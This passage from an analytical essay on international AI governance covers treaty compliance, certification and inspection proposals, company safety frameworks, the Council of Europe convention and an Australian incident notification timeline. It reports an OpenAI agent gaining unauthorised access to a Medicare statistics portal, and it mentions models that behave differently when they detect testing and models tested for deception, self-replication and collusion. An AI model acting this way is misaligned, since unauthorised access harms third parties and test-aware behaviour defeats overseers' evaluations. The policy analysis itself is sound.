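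These figures describe laws and official measures. To find out how firms behaved, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to company-formation firms in over 180 countries. International standards require these firms, which set up companies for clients, to identify their customers. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rule more often than firms in rich countries, though many of those countries had helped to write it.

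This result supports both sides. Tax havens had been under heavy pressure from FATF and others, and their firms seem to have changed, while firms in rich countries, which had been under less pressure, were laxer. An auditor who read only the statutes would have missed this, which is a good reason to test companies directly.

### Human rights treaties

Rawls and Taylor asked whether societies could endorse the same rights for different reasons. In 2002 the legal scholar Oona Hathaway tried to answer a separate question, whether governments that ratify human rights treaties then treat people better. Using data on 166 countries over nearly four decades, she compared ratification with records of genocide, torture, unfair trials, women's political representation and restrictions on civil liberties.

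Countries that had ratified a human rights treaty often had no better records than similar countries that had not, and sometimes had worse ones. Hathaway suggested that ratification lets a government express support for a norm and may relieve pressure to do more. Because monitoring and enforcement are weak, a government can win praise for ratifying without changing how it treats prisoners.

Critics objected that the correlation could be misleading. A government might ratify a torture convention because torture is already a problem in its country, just as ill people are more likely to see a doctor. The records also come from monitors whose methods change.

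In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons tried to account for governments' reasons for ratifying treaties and found that treaties could improve conduct, mainly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. She argues that treaties work through domestic politics, by putting an issue on the legislature's agenda, giving lawyers an argument and encouraging citizens to organise. Treaties change less in stable democracies, where people often have the promised protections already, and in stable dictatorships, where people cannot safely use them.

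Christopher Fariss made a further correction in 2014. Human rights monitors now look harder for abuses and count acts that earlier monitors ignored, so a government whose conduct has not changed can appear to get worse. After adjusting for this, he found that respect for physical integrity had improved over time and that states that had ratified the torture convention tended to have better records. The later work makes Hathaway's most pessimistic interpretation hard to defend, but it does not suggest that ratification alone restrains a determined government.

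### Conditions for real compliance

The cases differ in who benefits, who can see a breach and what happens to a state that stays out.

| Standard | Private benefit from complying | Visibility of breaches | Outside audit | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation safety | High: airlines can fly abroad | Fairly high: accidents and inspections | ICAO, plus American and European reviews | High for countries that need foreign routes |
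| Bank capital | Mixed: better reputation, but less lending | Low: banks can disguise bad loans | Basel Committee reviews | Low for large economies |
| Money laundering | Low, except for easier foreign payments | High for laws, low for conduct | FATF peer evaluation | High for small financial centres |
| Human rights | Low for the government | Often low: abuses happen in secret | UN committees, which rely heavily on states' own reports | Usually low |

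Aviation has all four advantages, so we cannot tell from this comparison which one matters most. Broader evidence favours the last. In a 2022 review cited by Trager and colleagues, Steven Hoffman and colleagues concluded that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, and that agreements with enforcement tied to trade and finance were the most likely to succeed.

Incident reporting on AI currently resembles bank capital rules more than aviation standards. A company gains little by admitting that its model escaped, outsiders may never find out, and no international body audits the regulators. The state-level benefits described earlier do not solve this problem, because a government may want reports that its companies would rather not send. Simmons's mechanism could help in countries where employees can safely speak to journalists and citizens can sue, but much less in China.

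### Certifying countries instead of companies

Jurisdictional certification is meant to give AI standards the advantages of aviation standards. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether each state enforces them. The organization would not cover military or intelligence systems.

1. National regulators, companies and outside experts agree on minimum standards through the organisation. Its board would include states with and without frontier developers, as well as technical experts and civil society.
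2. Each state writes the standards into its own law. One version would require licences for training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, for companies that use large amounts of compute, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation examines the state's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies the whole jurisdiction. A small state could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, but would still have to punish violations itself.
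4. Certified states refuse to import products that use AI from uncertified states. They may also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those states.
5. In the strictest version, a state has to put these trade restrictions into its own law to become certified.

The fifth step addresses a common problem with sanctions: every government would like another to bear the cost of imposing them. If the restrictions are already in each state's law, officials enforce them unless a legislature changes the law. But one large market could leave and lead others to follow.

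Whether a country joins depends on who has already joined. Suppose its companies earn $5 billion a year in profit from AI exports to the EU and $3 billion from those to China, and meeting the standards would cost $6 billion. If only the EU requires certification, staying out costs $5 billion, so the country stays out. If China also requires it, staying out costs $8 billion, so the country joins. Small groups of states could therefore start the scheme, as Trager and colleagues suggest, but they might need a major market to make it spread.

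States would have other reasons to join. They would be better protected from unsafe foreign systems, and poorer states could use the organisation's inspectors instead of training their own. Leading states could keep their companies' secrets, because their own regulators would deal with those companies and shield technical details from the international staff.

The import rule would be hard to enforce. Officials can stop an aircraft at an airport, but they cannot tell from looking at a German car whether an engineer used an uncertified country's model to write its braking software. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A rule limited to AI services and chips would be easier to enforce but would exert less pressure.

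### An agency that inspects for itself

Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, models a hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA grew out of a bargain in which countries got help with civilian nuclear technology and promised not to use it for weapons. Chesterman's agency would spread the benefits of AI in return for countries accepting a few prohibitions.

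The main prohibitions would cover autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and systems that might be impossible to control or contain. States would also have to ensure that every AI system was traceable to a legally responsible owner, operator or manufacturer. The agency would develop safety standards, share information about rogue systems, and receive notifications of emergencies that threatened other countries.

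Chesterman would therefore include some of the military uses that Trager and colleagues leave out. He also relies more on offering countries access to technology in exchange for accepting limits, and less on trade restrictions. That bargain may be weaker for AI than it was for nuclear power, because a country that can download a capable open-weight model has less reason to accept the limits.

The nuclear precedent has another weakness. Trager and colleagues point out that IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would mainly need to check the United States and China, two of the powers the nuclear system exempts. The IAEA can refer violations to the UN Security Council, but both countries have a veto there.

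Chesterman expects such an AI agency to be limited in what it can do alone, as the IAEA is. The IAEA had about 2,500 staff when he wrote, less than a quarter the size of Tokyo's fire department, and it depends on its member states for enforcement.

### What became of the proposals

Governments have created neither organisation. Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to set milestones, with agreement on the organisation's structure within six months. The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi produced declarations instead. The UN has set up a scientific panel and a discussion forum, but neither certifies or inspects anyone.

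Some parts of the proposals exist separately. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, the EU and Kenya, launched an international network of AI safety institutes to work on common tests, without China. The United States restricts chip exports, but it chooses the restricted countries largely for strategic reasons and does not offer to lift the controls for states that pass a safety audit.

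Chesterman predicted that states would probably accept a duty to notify each other soon after the first true AI emergency, if they had not done so before it. The nuclear precedent is the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, which Soviet officials did not promptly disclose. States concluded a convention on early notification that September. The timing of the US-China incident channel looks similar, since it followed the break-in at Hugging Face by two months. But the two governments have no agreed definition of an incident and are still far from such a convention.

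### What rivals could check

Rival states could begin by reading each other's published rules, which takes little effort and reveals no company secrets. They would see at once that the American state laws do not require reports of every stolen model. But they could not tell from the text whether anyone obeys the rules, and much of a state's practice may lie outside its statutes, as China's guidance and the classified American benchmark illustrate.

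Peer review of regulators, as ICAO and FATF practise it, would go further. A reviewer could ask how many incident reports an agency received last year, how long after each incident they arrived and what officials did about them. If an agency in a country with ten frontier developers had received none, the reviewer would have reason to doubt the reporting system. American reviewers would visit China's internet regulator, and Chinese reviewers would have to visit state offices in California, New York and Illinois as well as Washington.

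Reviewers would need access to real cases, which could expose weaknesses in a company's security. Regulators could hide company names and delay access until engineers had fixed them. Trager and colleagues see a further risk in the standards themselves. If one country discovers how to train a model with a tenth of the compute, it may want to lower the threshold without explaining why, because the explanation would help its rival.

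Inspecting computing facilities would be the most intrusive option. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) describes a demanding version, designed to enforce a halt to the development of AI much more capable than humans. The United States and China would track chips from the factory, use intelligence and power consumption data to look for undeclared data centres, and give inspectors continuing physical access to chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

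The limit is so low because 16 chips could reach 10²² FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues would require monitoring, in about 18 days if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. They would need about five years to reach 10²⁴, the proposed threshold for a ban. A company would need about 32,000 such chips to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ in three months. Inspectors have a good chance of finding a facility of that size, so they could check compliance with a compute threshold at the frontier without policing every small cluster.

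But counting operations says little about safety. The table compares what each method could establish about three duties.

| Duty | Published rules | Peer review of the regulator | Inspection of computing facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Whether the duty exists, and its deadline | Whether reports arrive and officials act on them | Very little, unless inspectors happen to find an incident |
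| Testing before release | Which tests the law requires | Whether officials read the results and ever object | Whether a large training run took place, but not how well anyone tested the model |
| Compute threshold | The number | Whether officials check companies' figures | Whether an undeclared run was under way |

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates a halt, and they concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They also acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Because more efficient algorithms could let developers do more with unmonitored chips, the plan also restricts research, which inspectors would find much harder to check than data centres.

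Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful in a 2025 report on verifying AI agreements. They identified six largely independent methods, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to chips and protection for whistleblowers. A state that evaded one might fail to evade another. However, some of the technology did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. For the next few years, rival states can probably check each other's rules and regulators better than what happens inside each other's data centres.

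### Where the analogies fail

Aviation standards had time to mature. ICAO's average audit score rose by about six points in a decade, and a 22-month delay in publishing the differences that states have reported is less serious when airlines fly the same aircraft for 20 years. AI developers might release several generations of models in those 22 months. The tests used to certify a country in January might no longer detect the most dangerous behaviour by December.

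AI also has no agreed equivalent of an airworthiness test. Engineers can load a wing until it breaks and compare the result with the forces it will meet in flight. An evaluator who fails to get dangerous instructions from a model may have found a safe model, or may not have asked in the right way. Some models, as TC260 warned, behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Until evaluators agree on what a pass means, developers may be certified for good paperwork rather than safe models, much as banks could meet Basel rules when supervisors accepted the banks' own descriptions of their bad loans.

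Market sanctions have worked mostly when powerful states used them against weaker ones. Kyrgyzstan needed European airspace far more than Europe needed Kyrgyz airlines. The EU did not face similar pressure over its capital rules, and neither the United States nor China would easily give in to an AI certifier. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or civilian nuclear power. Certification could bring other countries up to a standard that the United States and China already accepted, but it is much less likely to make those two accept one.

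AI regulators could be reviewed more often than aviation regulators because only a few jurisdictions have companies that train frontier models. ICAO has to cover 193 countries, and it completed fewer than 100 audits and related activities in three years. AI reviewers could start with the regulators in those few jurisdictions and return every few months, which would make the slow pace of the older systems less of a problem.

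## How AI companies shape and spread the standards

Only a few companies train frontier models, and each can apply a safety standard in many countries without a treaty. If OpenAI tests every model before release to see whether it could help people misuse pathogens, users in Brazil and Japan benefit even though neither country's legislature has voted on the test. But a company can drop a voluntary standard whenever it chooses.

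### One strict rule for every market

Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way European rules spread through companies' own choices. In her theory, this requires the EU to have a market too valuable to leave, officials who can enforce its rules, and the will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that can't move away, such as European customers, and companies must find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere than to make separate versions for different markets.

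Suppose a European rule requires a model to refuse more chemistry questions. If applying the rule worldwide would lose the developer $10 million a year in sales outside Europe, and a separate European version would cost $15 million a year to maintain, the developer will apply the rule everywhere. If the lost sales would be $40 million a year, it will keep two versions. If even the cheaper option costs more than the developer earns in Europe, it will leave the European market.

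The Brussels effect should be strongest for the protection of model weights. A thief needs only one copy, so a developer gains little by guarding its European copy better than the others. Testing also spreads fairly well, because the results are just as informative outside Europe. But a developer can launch elsewhere first and put off the European tests, or skip Europe altogether. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its multimodal Llama models from the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Incident reporting hardly spreads, since a company can report an incident to EU regulators without telling the US government.

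Bradford describes a second stage, in which companies that already follow a strict foreign rule ask their own legislature to impose it on domestic competitors, which would turn company practice into domestic law. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2026) doubts that Europe's early start has had much effect. He thinks the lack of American leadership mostly slowed serious regulation and gave technology companies more leverage. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are some evidence against his view, though they are much narrower than the EU's.

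The effect cannot link the American and Chinese markets directly, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China. But companies from both countries have users in Europe, so European law is the most likely source of a rule that both would follow.

### Three frameworks for the same dangers

Many developers have also published their own safety frameworks. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes their common structure as "if-then". One threshold identifies an ability that could enable extreme harm. If a model has that ability, another threshold sets how good the developer's safeguards must be before it can release the model or continue training.

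The table compares an American company's framework with one from China and one from the United Arab Emirates. It draws on *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and on summaries by the Emirati company G42. OpenAI has since decided to rewrite its framework, as Axios reported in August 2026.

| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (version 2, 2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2025) | G42 (2025) |
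|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | "High" for a significant increase in an existing route to severe harm, "Critical" for a new route without precedent | Yellow lines as early warnings, red lines for intolerable risks | Abilities that would help with biological weapons or cyberattacks |
| Testing | Tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities | Tests of dangerous abilities, considered together with where the model will run and what could cause harm | Tests throughout a model's life, with advice from outside experts |
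| When a model crosses a threshold | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled release. Red: suspend development or release | Stronger safeguards, changes to the model's behaviour, or limited release |

OpenAI and G42 set very similar thresholds for biological weapons. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide, in creating known biological or chemical threats. G42's threshold covers a model that helps someone with only introductory experience of biology. A model that could guide a first-year student through making a known pathogen would probably cross both.

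The Shanghai framework deals most directly with loss of control, while G42 lists autonomous operation only as a possible later addition. Researchers have used the Shanghai framework to test models for strategic deception, self-replication and collusion, as well as for risks involving weapons and cyberattacks. In their first round of tests, in 2025, no model crossed a red line, though most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. None of the test areas concerns forbidden speech, which is good evidence that Chinese experts can separate catastrophic risks from political ones, even if Chinese regulators often combine them.

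But the three frameworks were not developed independently. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and G42 credits METR and another Western non-profit, SaferAI, with helping to develop its framework. METR has also published a template for company frameworks, drawn mainly from the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice and available in French and Chinese. G42 also had commercial reasons to adopt American practice. It depends on American chips, and Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the company in 2024 came with security assurances that the American and Emirati governments had helped to shape. G42's framework shows that a practice can spread to a monarchy, but it is little evidence of what the Emirates would have chosen without American investors and suppliers.

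The shared structure also leaves developers a lot of discretion. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found that OpenAI's framework gives only illustrative examples of safeguards and specifies security controls in less detail than published security standards do. When OpenAI released GPT-5 under its "High" rules for biological and chemical risk, it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored use and acted against offending accounts. Another developer could promise to "sufficiently minimise" the same risk and do much less. The Shanghai framework is guidance for developers, and Alibaba and DeepSeek have not promised to follow it.

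### Who signed in Seoul and Brussels

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks for severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they set. Four more companies joined later.

G42 published its framework days before the Paris summit. According to The National (2025), the company also set up a board, led by its chief responsible AI officer, to oversee frontier AI.

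By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published policies. All 12 described safeguards for releasing models, but only nine stated conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Eight signatories were missing from METR's list, including all three Chinese ones (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) as well as France's Mistral and South Korea's Samsung. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made separate commitments through a domestic industry alliance in December 2024. These covered practices such as red-teaming, in which a developer attacks its own model to find weaknesses.

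The EU's Code of Practice is more demanding, because officials can compare a signatory's conduct with a detailed text. The European Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one relevant to the minimal set. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

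Meta had accepted the Seoul commitments, so it seems to have preferred a promise it could interpret itself. Since the Act binds companies whether or not they sign, a missing signature mainly makes it harder to tell how a company intends to comply.

Companies have nevertheless given legislators something to copy. The first company safety framework appeared in September 2023. Two years later, the EU's Code and California's SB 53 both called for developers to define levels of dangerous capability, which many developers had already done. This is the best evidence that standards developed by companies help states converge, though the Code and SB 53 specify much less than the companies' policies about what a developer must do at each level.

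### Promises that a company can rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer would achieve little if less careful developers carried on.

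Companies face the same dilemma as the states in the two-state model. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework also allowed the company to adjust its requirements, subject to some conditions, if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Competition can therefore weaken a voluntary standard even when the companies believe in it. California's law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, because the law only requires developers to publish and justify important changes to their frameworks. A law that required every developer to pause in the same circumstances would remove Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise, at least within that country.

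On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, as Dario Amodei had just proposed for the whole industry. According to the Indian news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Musk's post endorsed the idea but did not commit xAI to it. The evaluators could be more valuable than another promise about safeguards, because they could see whether the company was keeping its existing promises.

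Later that month, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevents them from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
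2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes the same assessment from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the whole arrangement.

The concern about unintended access followed several such incidents earlier in the year. It resembles TC260's warning about models that take permissions without authorisation, so American companies and Chinese officials now describe one of the main dangers in similar terms. Because the controls apply during training, they would also protect a company's customers in other countries.

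However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not provide a common auditor or testing method. One company could hire an auditor to examine dozens of controls and another could ask for a review of five, and both would have met their commitments. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could narrow such differences. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Companies may therefore need a government's permission before agreeing to anything that delays a product.

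The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. Its text says only that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Crowell & Moring compares the Accord to the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from similar companies in 2023, and notes that the FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, contains many of the same principles. In early December the companies agreed to dates for some of the measures. According to CNA, they "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January, a weaker promise than the one to hire auditors.

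### Companies as drafters and lobbyists

Legislators need the companies' help because the companies know the most about frontier models. In a 2025 working-paper version of his essay, Chesterman notes that about 70% of new AI PhD graduates go to industry, up from about 20% two decades earlier. In 2021 Google spent about $1.5 billion on its subsidiary DeepMind, as much as the US government allocated to all non-defence academic research on AI. A regulator may therefore have to ask employees of the company being tested whether a safety test is any good.

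Companies also use their knowledge to propose laws. On 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his order on reviewing frontier models, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint lists duties without stating the steps that must come before the most important ones, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits. If Congress enacted the duties without those steps, companies could complete their audits on time, but the audits might be impossible to compare.

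Lobbying may also explain why the Trump order gives the government 30 days with a model instead of the 90 in a draft from May. PPC Land (2026) cites a consultant who says Trump postponed signing the 90-day version after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser. This is one consultant's account, and officials may have had other reasons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order that Trump signed, according to Fortune (2026).

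But the companies do not always want the same rules. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that was stricter than SB 53, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic gave that bill qualified support, later endorsed SB 53 and has proposed a federal law of its own. A company that already pays for testing has a commercial reason to want its competitors to pay for it too. Each government may listen mainly to its own companies and adopt the tests they already use. Laws with the same headings would then require different work, which would hinder convergence.

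### Whether power has moved from states to companies

Chesterman argues that the most important division in AI governance may be between public and private power rather than between East and West. By 2022, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked. He compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which controlled half of world trade in the early nineteenth century and had its own army. These companies have no armies, but he thinks their cultural and political influence may be greater.

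In Chesterman's view, the people who want AI restrained cannot do it, and the companies that could restrain it do not want to if doing so would reduce their profits. International organisations offer little help because they are built for states. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, in March 2024, only encouraged the private sector to obey the law. If Chesterman is right, agreement between Washington and Beijing would achieve less than diplomats hope, because neither government would control the technology.

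Chesterman's comparison of AI companies to the East India Company also supports the opposite conclusion. He recounts that Britain ended the Company's rule in 1858, after the Indian Rebellion, and took over its territories and armies. He accepts that governments could nationalise AI companies in the same way if the technology became essential to national security, but sees no appetite for it at present. He is therefore describing a lack of political will at least as much as a lack of power, and that will can return quickly after a disaster.

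States also have less drastic ways to control companies. American officials decide which foreign companies can buy the most advanced chips, and Chinese officials can make a company wait months to launch a chatbot. Italy builds no model comparable to OpenAI's, but OpenAI wanted customers there. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks, until it had added privacy notices and age checks.

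Chesterman writes that only China has successfully broken up technology companies, in a purge from 2020 to 2023, but his example of Alibaba's division into six overstates what happened. Alibaba announced the reorganisation itself and kept the six units under one holding company. It then cancelled plans to spin off its cloud business, blaming American restrictions on chips, which therefore helped keep the company together.

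The argument is more convincing for countries with small markets and no frontier developer. Chesterman cites a UN advisory body's finding that seven countries take part in all the most prominent international AI governance initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred take part in none. If one of those hundred-plus countries banned an unsafe American model, the developer might hardly notice the lost sales. Such a country may benefit more from a rule that companies follow everywhere than from one it enacts alone.

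### How independent Chinese companies are

Chesterman acknowledges in a footnote that some authoritarian governments use technology companies to strengthen their own power. He considers this a limited exception, because the companies are usually doing surveillance or other work that the government has outsourced to them. For AI standards, it could matter a great deal whether a Chinese company's promise is its own or the government's.

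Chinese developers differ in their ties to the state. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institute. Zhipu has state investors, while DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund. ByteDance and Alibaba are private companies, but state-linked investors hold 1% stakes in some of their subsidiaries, and at ByteDance the stake came with a seat on the subsidiary's board. Chinese law also requires companies to allow Communist Party organisations within them.

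Ownership is only part of Beijing's influence over companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later, officials stopped what would have been the largest share offering in history, by Ant Group, a payments company he controlled. American companies also depend on government favour, but they can sue the administration and sometimes win. A Chinese developer has no comparable protection if it openly resists Beijing.

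Chinese companies can still influence rules before officials finish them. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final version, published that July after a public consultation, only required them to take effective measures to improve the data, and it exempted research that companies did not offer to the public. Beijing wants these companies to succeed, so it has reason to listen when they say a rule is unworkable.

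Chinese companies' lack of independence from their government has mixed effects on convergence. If Beijing required its developers to test for loss of control, it could probably make them comply faster than Washington could, with less risk of a lawsuit. It could also order them to hide a failed test from foreigners. A Chinese company's voluntary promise is therefore weak evidence of what it will do if the government objects.

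Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese developer wanting to report an incident to the EU's AI Office might have to ask Beijing first. If a major Chinese developer signed the EU's Code, that would be some evidence that Beijing was willing to let such reports leave the country.

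## Where a shared standard loses its hold on companies

The need for Beijing's permission is one of several obstacles to getting companies to follow an international safety standard. Governments first have to agree on a text that covers companies. They then need laws that apply to the right models, a way to detect breaches, and penalties large enough to deter them. A company can escape the standard if any of these is missing.

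### A treaty with an option for companies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reported that the organisation's 46 member states negotiated it over two years with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States. China did not take part.

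The convention is mainly about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it contains a weak version of one duty in the minimal set. Under Article 16, parties must, "where appropriate", require testing before an AI system's first use.

Article 3 requires each party to apply the whole convention to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party only has to "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's main obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The party must announce its choice in a declaration, which it may later change.

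The convention therefore applies in full to a company that screens visa applications for a government. If the same company sells a chatbot to the public, its obligations depend on which option the state picked.

The option was a compromise. According to press reports from early 2024, American negotiators wanted the convention to cover private companies only in states that opted in, while the European Commission wanted it to cover them everywhere. Because most frontier developers are American, supporters of the American position could argue that a treaty without the United States would achieve little, and critics could reply that a treaty that exempted private developers would miss most frontier AI.

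In late October 2026, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 20 states and the EU as signatories. Only the EU had ratified the convention, in May 2026. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, at least three of which must be members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member. Australia helped negotiate the convention but has not signed it.

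Three signatories have explained how they will treat companies. The EU will apply the main obligations through its AI Act, so the convention adds little to what European law already requires. Norway will also apply the main obligations. Ukraine has chosen other measures but has not named them.

The United States signed in September 2024 but has no declaration in the database. A later administration that wanted to ratify could describe a voluntary arrangement, such as the White House accord, as its "other appropriate measures". Another party might object that an unenforceable promise does not fulfil a binding obligation. The convention has no court to settle the dispute, so the parties would have to negotiate.

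### When a state answers for a company

A state can be responsible for a company's conduct even if it has signed no AI treaty. This depends mainly on whether the conduct counts as the state's own, which lawyers call attribution. The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual tests in 2001. A state is responsible for a company's conduct if the company exercises governmental authority, if it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

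These tests are hard to meet. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to hold the United States responsible for abuses by the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, whom it had armed and financed, because the United States had not effectively controlled the operations in question. If an American developer's agent breaks into a foreign computer and no official asked for it, the break-in is almost certainly not an act of the United States. An investor's stake in an AI company is a much weaker tie than the one between the United States and the Contras, so the 1% stakes that state-linked investors hold in some Chinese companies would not make an accident at one of those companies an act of China. But an order from the Chinese government to conceal an accident would be China's own act.

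Under the duty of due diligence, a state may be at fault for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a harm, even if the harm cannot be attributed to it. In the Corfu Channel case in 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mine explosions that killed more than 40 British sailors. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned approaching ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, a tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941 for damage to land in Washington State caused by fumes from a privately owned smelter.

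In a 2010 case about a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the court added that due diligence requires a state both to adopt rules and to enforce them on private operators. A government that practised mock compliance would therefore fail to meet this duty.

It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. The Law Commission's 2001 draft rules on cross-border harm would require a state to notify others of an emergency without delay, but they cover only harm with physical consequences, which excludes copying files from a foreign server. Governments agreed at the UN in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory to commit internationally wrongful acts through computer networks, but this norm is voluntary. On a strict reading, it may not cover a company's accident, because international law mostly defines wrongful acts as acts of states. Germany and Japan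 consider due diligence binding in cyberspace, while Israel has said it sees no such rule.

A further difficulty is that if a state is at fault only for dangers it knew about, a government that never asks its companies for incident reports will be held responsible for less than one that does. Courts can avoid rewarding ignorance by asking what a government should have known, as the court in effect did with Albania, but a minefield in coastal waters is much easier to notice than one bad run among a laboratory's experiments.

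There is also no accepted list of the reasonable steps a state should take when its companies train frontier models. Matching domestic laws could help create one. If the EU, China and most American states required developers to report incidents and test models, a government that required neither would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable steps. Convergence would then put some legal pressure on countries that had never agreed to the standard, but only if courts or other governments were willing to apply it.

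### How long it took Australia to find out

An incident in 2026 tested how well a government learns about an AI failure that begins abroad. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. The information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

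Documents released in Australia's parliament in November show where the time went. The table uses the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which puts the breach early on 19 June because of the time difference.

| Period | What was happening | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach | 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI had documented it but had not told Australia | 29 |
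| 10 to 19 September | The notice was making its way to the prime minister's office | 9 |

The first figure is an upper limit because OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, and someone may have noticed it a little earlier. The team found it while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs.

Australia's nine days are embarrassing in a different way. OpenAI emailed an address where members of the public report security weaknesses, and nobody at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, read the email for almost 36 hours. Staff did not confirm the weakness until 15 September. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California earlier that month, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had already documented the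 breach when they met.

### Whether any law required earlier notice

None of the reporting duties already in force clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. The table sets out the most relevant ones.

| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | Why it probably did not help |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer, to the state's emergency services office | Nobody died or was injured, and there was no catastrophic harm |
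| EU AI Act | The developer of a systemic-risk model, to the AI Office | The harm was probably not serious enough, and internal research may fall outside the Act |
| Australia's 72-hour rule for intrusions | The organisation that suffers the intrusion | Services Australia had not noticed it |
| Australia's privacy law | The organisation that holds the personal data | There was no sign that the agent had accessed any |

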